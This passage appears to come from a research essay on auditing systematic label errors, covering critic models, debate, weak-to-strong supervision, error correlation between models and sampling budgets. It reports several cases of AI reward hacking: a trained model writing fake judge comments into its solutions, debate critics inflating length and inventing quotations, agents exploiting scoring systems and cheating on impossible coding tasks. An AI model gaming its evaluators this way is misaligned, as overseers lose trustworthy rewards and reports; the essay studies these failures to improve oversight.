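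Critiques also help people find errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recount in *FindTheFlaws* that evaluators who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than they found unaided. A stated flaw is more useful than a bare verdict because the evaluator can check it. But critique can correct an oversight much more easily than a wrong standard. Someone reading an X-ray who has overlooked a hairline crack can look again at the spot a critic describes. If the hospital has told its readers that hairline cracks don't count as fractures, though, the reader may agree that the crack is there and still record "no fracture".

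### Training a critic on inserted bugs

A critic trained only on human ratings learns to write criticisms that people approve of. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) adds a different source of labels by having contractors insert subtle bugs into model-written code. The researchers used this code, together with human ratings, to train a critic called CriticGPT.

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those from ChatGPT and from people. The human reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but some lacked the specialist knowledge that the code required. According to the paper, these reviewers don't represent the best possible human performance.

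The label on an inserted bug doesn't depend on whether reviewers notice the bug. If every reviewer overlooks leap-year mistakes, ordinary ratings will mark programs with these mistakes as correct, and a critic trained on those ratings will learn to ignore them. But if a contractor deliberately breaks the leap-year rule in a working program, the researchers know the program is wrong even if every reviewer approves it.

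Having contractors insert bugs only works for mistakes they know are mistakes. If they all believe that every fourth year is a leap year (1900 wasn't), none of them will insert that error as a bug.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training answers that people had rated flawless, which is close to a successful label audit. But someone still had to accept that each problem was real, so the result mainly concerns errors that people recognise once a critic points them out.

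Critics also invent flaws, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. When most answers are correct, even a modest rate of invention can produce more false complaints than valid ones. If 30 of 1,000 answers are flawed, a critic that finds 80% of the flaws and invents a flaw in 10% of the correct answers will make 24 valid complaints and 97 false ones. An evaluator who expects four in five complaints to be wrong may dismiss the valid ones too, especially when they contradict something the evaluator already believes.

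### How well models find errors marked by experts

The datasets in *FindTheFlaws* test critics on harder material. Recchia and colleagues collected long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's explanation of the error. The researchers asked five models, the newest from early 2025, to say whether each solution was flawed and, if so, to identify the error.

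In medicine, science and mathematics, the best models were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but they differed more in how well they identified the error, with GPT-4o doing much worse than the others. A model can therefore be right that a solution is wrong without giving an evaluator the correct reason. In Lojban, every model did significantly worse than the human experts.

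The medical results show that qualified people often accept plausible but flawed arguments. The researchers chose exam questions so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, then asked clinicians to assess its long answers. Individual clinicians accepted 92% of the correct answers and 56% of the flawed ones. They described the same problem as the reference expert for only 34% of the flawed answers. Nearly all the models did better than these clinicians at both judging the answers and describing their flaws.

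Partway through the study, the researchers began telling clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician's agreement with the exam's answer key then rose from 46% to 58%, while the others' agreement didn't change. A general warning that a source is unreliable doesn't necessarily help people find its errors.

Recchia and colleagues excluded 97 of the 319 questions from their results because neither of the two clinicians chose the key's answer. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs dependable labels, but it also removes the questions on which the key is most likely to be wrong. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could find errors in the key itself.

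### What judges learn from labels of inserted errors

Inserting errors can leave clues unrelated to why the result is wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a judge model reads the log of an AI agent's work and names the step where the agent went wrong. One set has 311 runs of an agent playing a text game for 30 steps. The benchmark's makers inserted an error at one step in each run.

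Because of how they did this, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, regardless of the reasoning's content. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the labels, then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, so that the last step with reasoning was no longer the faulty one. They did not move the error.

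| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not fine-tuned | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the same added text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points, so fine-tuning had made the judges depend on where the reasoning stopped. In every answer that became wrong, the judge picked a step after the error, usually near the end of the log but not simply the new last step.

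This experiment shows that a judge can learn to predict labels almost perfectly without checking the work they describe. The labels were correct, so the experiment doesn't show a judge learning false ones. But a judge like this would reproduce wrong labels just as accurately if the same clue predicted them.

It also suggests caution about critics trained on inserted bugs, which may be worse at finding natural errors. In another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple classifier that reads the words of one step at a time. Both had an overall accuracy of 50.3%. The classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of errors that agents had made on their own, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The natural errors mostly came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the difference. It is reassuring that CriticGPT found problems in answers rated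 flawless, because nobody had inserted those problems.

### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model picks the winner without needing to be able to solve the problem. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give a debater defending the truth the advantage.

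Recchia and colleagues describe a case in which debate might fail, where two models debate which word is most likely to come next in a technical document. A model may predict the word correctly from thousands of small statistical patterns that it can't explain, while another word has a simple argument in its favor. Debate would then favor the answer that is easier to defend. The same could happen wherever a model's pattern recognition is better than its explicit reasoning, which may well include reading X-rays.

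Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. In experiments where debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. As Elasky and colleagues note, this suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Quoting evidence wouldn't necessarily help a judge who has already seen it and misinterpreted it, such as a radiologist who has misread an X-ray.

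Elasky and colleagues therefore tested judges that could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions.

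| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The benefit came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique produced most of the benefit.

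Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. But the pattern is consistent with the idea that a critic helps by supplying information the judge lacks. A critic that has learned the same errors as the judge has no such information about the cases where both are wrong.

### Debate during training

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses debate to improve the labels that a strong student trains on. Two models argue for and against each answer to a science question, and the weak supervisor reads their final explanations before labeling the answer. The arguments may correct some of the supervisor's mistakes, but the supervisor still decides which argument to believe.

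In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind added debate to reward training. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution, and the judge's approval was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge rejected it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure results.

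Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes by writing comments in its solutions as if it were the judge. Almost every solution contained such comments by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers supplied the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

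Debate also created new ways to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics made up quotations from the solutions they attacked. Letting the solver reply helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

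### When the judge starts with a false belief

Few debate experiments have controlled what the judge believes beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about a real scientific or technological development that most people know little about. For example, a judge who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would be likely to misjudge a narrower claim about American policy toward them in the 1970s. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite versions of the narrower claim.

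People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When they questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes raised the figure to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when the votes were weighted by confidence.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The researchers wrote a belief into the judges' instructions, and the table shows how often judges given a false belief were right.

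| AI judge told to hold a false belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Two of these judges became less accurate after a debater defended the truth. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the judges may have been following the instruction to hold the belief. Without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before the debate. Its accuracy also fell in this version, to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

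Discussion among several AI judges worked better when the judges were different models. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five models and gave them different personas, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Adding more copies of the same judge didn't significantly improve accuracy.

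### When the debaters share the mistake

In their experiments, Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, so one debater always defended the truth. The debaters probably also knew the right answers. Debate seems less likely to help when the debaters share the judge's error.

Suppose two copies of a model trained on the hospital's labels examine a faint fracture, and a reader from the same hospital is the judge. Both copies would say "no fracture", so if they can choose their sides, there will be no debate. If one is told to argue for a fracture, it may look harder at the image and find the crack. But it would also have to argue for a fracture on a healthy wrist, and the reader would have to tell the good argument from the bad one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. The study used subjective questions,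 but if the result also holds for factual ones, the copy defending the shared error would have an advantage.

Defenders of debate can reply that a debater can win by exposing a false claim that everyone else accepts, so training should reward models for looking for such claims. This is a good argument if a debater can find evidence against the claim and the judge will accept it, but neither is guaranteed. The judge decides who wins, so a debater whose correct argument is rejected loses, and training makes that argument less likely.

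Making the judge more accurate isn't always enough to fix this. In the tenancy law example, evaluators tend to prefer confident wrong answers. Suppose a critic has the following effect on their judgments:

| | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy, if half the answers are right | 20% | 30% |

The critic makes the evaluators more accurate, but a wrong answer still earns three times as much reward as a right one, so training favors wrong answers. Training will favor right answers only when evaluators accept them more often than wrong ones. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people improved on average, which suggests that debate can sometimes achieve this, at least when a debater knows the truth.

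Kenton and colleagues also found that knowing the correct answer doesn't make it easy to convince a judge. Their critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained it on the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent.

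The closest experiment on shared errors is *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026). Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's answers and answered again over several rounds. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered the question the same number of times without seeing the others' answers. The researchers tested three open models on questions that included reasoning problems, moral judgments and harmful requests.

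On questions with a reference answer, discussion improved accuracy over a simple vote by about one percentage point at most. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than in the control condition, depending on the model. Many copies also changed their answers before working through the others' arguments. When the researchers interrupted Qwen3.5-9B immediately after it had read the other answers, it had already made 65.4% of its eventual answer changes, compared with 22.3% in the control condition.

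By the researchers' measure, the three copies in discussion came to provide little more than one independent opinion, so an auditor who counted them as three would be overconfident. The experiment shows that discussion can spread errors among similar models. It doesn't test whether competition would prevent this, because the debate had no judge or opposing sides and the copies gained nothing by exposing a mistake.

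### Errors in research done by AI

The same difficulty arises if AI systems carry out the research meant to make later systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such research could look convincing and still be badly wrong, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Irving co-wrote the paper, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute.

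Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers estimate the chance that the next is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't observe scheming directly or safely wait for a disaster, so they have to judge how likely it is from honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A system trained on such judgments will make errors in its research, and reviewers will tend to miss them, as with chatbots trained for approval.

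Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden errors than human research. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. They give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. AI systems could also produce too much research for people to review carefully, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

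Research can mislead people even when no individual paper contains an error, if the papers' uncertainties are correlated. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers test it. Each has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model isn't scheming and a 40% chance if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result even if the model is scheming. Ten reassuring results then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 9%, and a hundred more based on the same assumption would barely reduce it further.

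Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate in its present form would reveal errors that evaluators share. Debate breaks a large claim into smaller ones that a judge can assess, but some of those will still require the kind of judgment that people get wrong. Existing methods also have no good way to combine conclusions whose uncertainties are connected.

One reply is that science has always contained shared errors and has usually corrected them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but argue that safety researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument seems weaker for the parts of the research that people can check safely. For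 example, the Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong generalization exploited their scoring system in several ways, and the researchers noticed, partly because they had correct answers to compare with.

Human researchers also share assumptions and biases, so automated research might not be worse. The paper gives plausible reasons to expect that it would be, but no measurements comparing the two. Its examples of current failures include Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, according to the paper.

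Bowkis and colleagues also suggest ways to test their concerns. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work that experts can already assess, or AI agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. Researchers could also hide errors in a collection of papers and see which review methods find them. As with the bugs inserted into code, the testers would know where the errors were, but they could only hide kinds they already understood.

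## What can an auditor with independent information find?

An auditor can compare the labels with information from another source to find errors that nobody planted. A hospital that suspects its readers are mislabeling X-rays could run a model trained on other hospitals' images on them, send some patients for CT scans, or pay an outside specialist to recheck some of the labels. How much this helps depends on whether the other source is wrong about different cases than the labels are.

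Suppose 100 of 1,000 image labels are wrong, and an outside model also gets 100 of the images wrong. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, they overlap on about 10 images. If the model learned from the same textbooks as the hospital's readers, the overlap might be 60.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Correlated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Images that both get wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 90 | 40 |
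| Correct labels flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 50% | 50% |

A specialist who reviewed every flag would confirm half of them in both cases, so they could not tell from the review that the model had missed 60 errors instead of 10. The labels would even look cleaner when the mistakes overlap more, because the model would flag 80 labels instead of 180.

### Models that never trained on the labels

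Confident learning requires models trained on the suspect data, so they learn any error that is common enough in it. A large language model can often judge the same examples without that training. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and three other models. The researchers sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets whose labels record whether a short text agrees with its source. Each model judged every example under four prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. Two of the researchers then judged every example where this average contradicted the label, without seeing the label or the models' answer.

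| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the researchers found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one case, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The dataset labeled the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with the source, but the models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent. In general, when the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two thirds of the time.

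The corrections also changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and its AUROC went from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had finetuned on the original labels, fell from second to eighth. This is what one would expect if DeBERTa had learned some of the datasets' errors and received credit for repeating them on the original test set. However, the comparison favors the language models. The researchers rechecked only the labels that those models disputed, so any error the models shared with the labels still counts as correct. The error rates in the table are too low for the same reason.

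Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used newer models to audit HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 pairs of chatbot replies in which people marked the better one. Asking a leading model about every pair would be expensive, so they first used a smaller model to choose suspects. They measured how probable it found the recorded choice, both on its own and after seeing a similar pair with its label:

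change = log P(label | this pair, a similar labeled pair) − log P(label | this pair)

They averaged this change over the 15 most similar pairs and compared the average with those of the neighbors. An unusually low value means that similar labels make this one less plausible, for example because it contradicts them. An unusually high value mostly occurs when the model rates the recorded choice as very implausible until it is given similar examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each suspect pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong. In one confirmed error, a user who had been drinking asked about driving, and the labeler had preferred a reply that suggested a test drive.

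In the test set of 8,552 pairs, the method flagged 450 suspects, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors among them and their neighbors. Song and colleagues then had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same material. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38.

Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how strict each model was about calling a label wrong. Their own figures suggest that strictness can't be the whole explanation. The three models found an error in 38%, 35% and 25% of the comparisons. If they had differed only in strictness, the other two would have found every error that the strictest one found, and any two models would have agreed on at least 87% of comparisons. But they agreed on only 60% to 68%, compared with about 54% to 57% expected if they had decided independently at those rates. So the models were not just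 repeating one another, but many of these pairs may not have a clearly better reply. Nobody asked people to judge the pairs again, so the most defensible count is 38, and the count of 191 rests on one model's judgment.

The audit seems to have found mostly labels that conflict with the rest of the data, which a model trained on the data could also have disputed. The researchers trained a chatbot on the dataset's training pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that uses human preferences without a separate reward model. Near the end of training, the chatbot favored the recorded choice in 71% of a clean sample of those pairs, but in only 41% of the pairs that Gemini had judged wrong. It had failed to learn these errors even though it was training on them, whereas a consistent error, such as a shared preference for flattery, should have been easy to learn.

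The suspects with unusually high values are more relevant to systematic errors. If every rater makes the same mistake, a model that would choose correctly will assign the recorded choice a low probability at first and a higher one after seeing the mistake repeated. In samples of about 350 pairs, Gemini found fault with 36.6% of the high-value suspects and 19.7% of randomly chosen pairs. Checking high-value suspects could therefore expose an error that all the raters share, provided that neither the scoring model nor Gemini learned the same error in training.

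### When outside models make the same mistakes

Two models from different companies may have read much of the same text and so acquired the same misconceptions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. It builds on an older measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

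Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. κ subtracts this expected agreement because any two accurate models agree often. In the X-ray example, if we treat the hospital's readers as one of the models, κ is 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and (0.92 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.56, when both misread the same 60 images.

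Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. The new measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects both faults. Observed agreement becomes the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. For questions with k options, expected agreement is

p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

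where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Suppose two models are fully confident in every answer, and each gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right. Expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If both are right on 60 questions and choose the same wrong option on another 16, observed agreement is 0.76, and CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study models that grade other models. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B,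 which scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 51%. A judge that shares a model's misconception will probably mark the mistaken answer as correct, and a model checking labels would do the same with a mistaken label.

Strong students also gained more from a weak supervisor when their initial mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. It shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy, so that gap may explain most of the raw relationship.

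The same experiment shows that a supervisor can be right where the student is wrong. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors and 86.3% for students trained on reference labels, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.46. When the supervisor was right and the student trained on reference labels was wrong, the student trained on weak labels was still right 42.2% of the time. A student that combined everything either model got right would reach 89.2%. An auditor who always sides with the more capable model would therefore overrule some correct labels.

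The finding that has worried people most is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by sorting 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those from other developers in its group. If this trend continues, auditors will gain less from asking a second model even as they come to depend on models more.

A less worrying explanation for part of the trend is that some of the shared mistakes are errors in the answer key. If two models always know the truth and the key is wrong on 5% of questions, both models score 95%, they always give the same answer, and their CAPA is 1, the highest possible value. As models improve, errors in the key should make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes, so measured similarity would rise even if no real misconception were spreading. The researchers checked whether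 harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect, but this doesn't rule out errors in the key. Separating the two explanations would require rechecking the questions on which capable models agree with one another but disagree with the key.

The 130 models also date from before February 2025, and the results are correlations. An auditor can still use CAPA to choose a second model. Among models of similar ability, the one whose mistakes on a trusted test overlap least with the first model's is likely to find the most new errors.

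### Measuring something else

A second reader of the same X-ray may repeat the first reader's mistake, because both learned the same rules for reading it. A different kind of measurement can avoid that mistake if its errors have different causes.

Knee osteoarthritis provides an example. Doctors grade its severity from X-rays on a standard scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade. Among patients with the same grade, those from some racial and poorer groups report more pain than others. This led some people to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress, according to an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). In 2021, Pierson and colleagues tested whether the grades were instead missing damage visible in the X-rays. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents their study as a case of machine learning designed to remedy a health disparity.

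Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, rather than the radiologists' grades. A network trained to predict the grades would have learned to disregard whatever was omitted from them. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review, describes the design. The training data came from 2,877 people and the validation data from another 1,295, with repeated observations for most of them. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, as a secondary target.

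The researchers compared the racial gap in average pain before and after adjusting for the severity of patients' X-rays. If one group's pain is 10 points worse on average, but 9 points worse among patients with equally severe X-rays, then severity accounts for 10% of the gap. The radiologists' severity grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap (95% confidence interval, 3% to 16%), while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. Since the network's only input was the X-rays, this is good evidence that the images contain information about the gap that the grades leave out.

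Reported pain is a poor label for the state of a single knee, because people rate pain differently and a bad night's sleep can change their answer. But these errors mostly don't depend on what the X-ray shows, so they average out like random label errors, unlike a radiologist's consistent failure to notice a kind of damage. An auditor can therefore use a noisy measurement to find a flaw in a more precise one, provided their errors are unrelated. The flaw shows up only as a pattern across many patients, so the auditor still can't tell which individual grades are wrong.

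The network might also have used something in the images that correlates with race or income but doesn't cause pain, such as the type of X-ray machine at a particular clinic. Explaining more of the gap doesn't rule this out. A stronger test would be to treat the knees that the network rates as severe and see whether the patients' pain is relieved. Even if the network's predictions are sound, more than half of the racial gap remains unexplained.

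Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) had already suggested that the grades leave something out. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, they suggested that X-rays seemed only weakly related to knee pain because researchers had not used the most informative features. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, to distinguish painful knees from others. More recently, in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) examine racial disparities in pain and knee replacement across different types of the disease.

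To look for missed fractures, a hospital could train a model to predict from X-rays which patients came back within a month with worse pain, instead of predicting the readers' labels. Many patients would return for unrelated reasons, but if those with faint lines on their X-rays returned unusually often, the hospital would know to order CT scans for such patients.

### Rechecking a sample of labels

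The two worlds that Li and Cai constructed, which look identical without information about the true answers, show why an auditor may need trusted labels. The number required depends on how common the error is. If an error affects a share p of cases, the chance that n random checks include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 2% of cases, an auditor who checks 150 randomly chosen cases has about a 5% chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of seeing no affected case. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs about 3/p checks, where p is the fraction of cases affected. An error in 0.5% of cases therefore requires about 600 checks.

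One wrong label isn't enough to show a pattern. If the error affects 2% of labels, an auditor who checks 150 at random would expect to find three cases, but has only a 58% chance of finding at least three. A good guess about where the error lies helps much more than extra random checks. If all the errors are in faint-looking images, and these make up 5% of the data, then 40% of such images are mislabeled. Ten random checks among them would miss the error only 0.6% of the time.

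This calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker recognises only a share s of them, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − ps)ⁿ.

| Share of the errors that the checker recognises | Chance that 150 checks find none |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 0% | 100% |

The last row would be the same with 15,000 checks. The hospital is in this situation if its own readers recheck the faint fractures, so it needs a CT scanner or a reader with different training.

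*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) shows both what fresh checkers can find and what they still miss. It describes a large project in which people relabeled four collections of photographs that developers use to train and test systems for locating objects. Annotators went over each image three times to mark objects that earlier passes had missed, others drew boxes around the objects, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. Experts then checked a sample of images for objects that were still missing.

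| Dataset | Increase in labeled objects | Objects missing before | Objects missing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 60% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 40% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

Most of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together, so the original annotators' errors were systematic. Some differences between the two sets of labels were not mistakes, because KITTI's makers had deliberately left some regions unlabeled. The new annotators searched much harder but still missed some objects, and the experts who counted those may have overlooked others.

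Penquitt and colleagues also used the new labels to test automatic methods for finding label errors. Methods that had worked well on artificially added errors performed poorly on real ones, missing many and flagging too many correct labels as errors.

Checkers who see the recorded label can also repeat its errors. For Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, people who saw a proposed class for an object chose that class clearly more often than people who saw none. The effect was weak or absent for KITTI. An auditor can avoid this effect by hiding the recorded label from the checker, as Nahum and colleagues did.

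### Where to spend a limited budget

Trusted labels are often expensive, so a developer has to decide how many to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no language tasks. A small model supplied weak labels, and the datasets' reference labels served as the trusted ones. The researchers assumed a trusted label costs ten times as much as a weak one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on the weak labels and then on the trusted ones, splitting each budget between the two in different ways.

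The table gives the best result for each budget, measured by the number of trusted labels it could buy.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, because a few dozen trusted labels were too few to train on. A mixture worked best on a medium budget, and buying only trusted labels worked best on a large one. At a budget of 257, a 90% share of weak labels means roughly 130 trusted labels and 1,300 weak ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. The model learned most of the task from the weak labels, until another weak label added less than a trusted one would.

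Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 256 or 1,024 trusted labels did not reliably draw out what the 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they drew out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's finetuning service accepted, though its earlier training may have made this test especially easy. These results suggest that a small trusted set may be enough to make a model give the right answers it already knows instead of imitating the weak labels.

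Mallen and Belrose also tried using the trusted labels on the examples where the model was least certain after training on the weak labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 and made little difference at other budgets. But it is a poor way to look for systematic errors, because a model that has learned such an error is confident about it.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) direct checks toward the labels that matter most for the auditor's purpose. They worked with 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, where conservation projects may earn credits according to the diversity of species they protect. Mislabeling a few cattle as lions would add a rare species to the count, while confusing two common antelopes would barely change it. The diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts checked them, so label errors had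 inflated it by 65%.

Their method, ATLAS, divides the records into groups by submitted label and other known details, such as which camera took the picture. After each check, it updates its prediction of how the experts would correct the remaining records in each group. It then chooses the next group with a probability roughly proportional to

M · σ

where M is the number of unchecked records in the group and σ is how much their effect on the score is likely to vary. If the auditor only wants the overall error rate, σ is √(e(1 − e)) for a predicted error rate e. Of two groups of 500 records with predicted error rates of 50% and 2%, the first has a σ of 0.5 and the second 0.14, so about 78% of these checks go to the first.

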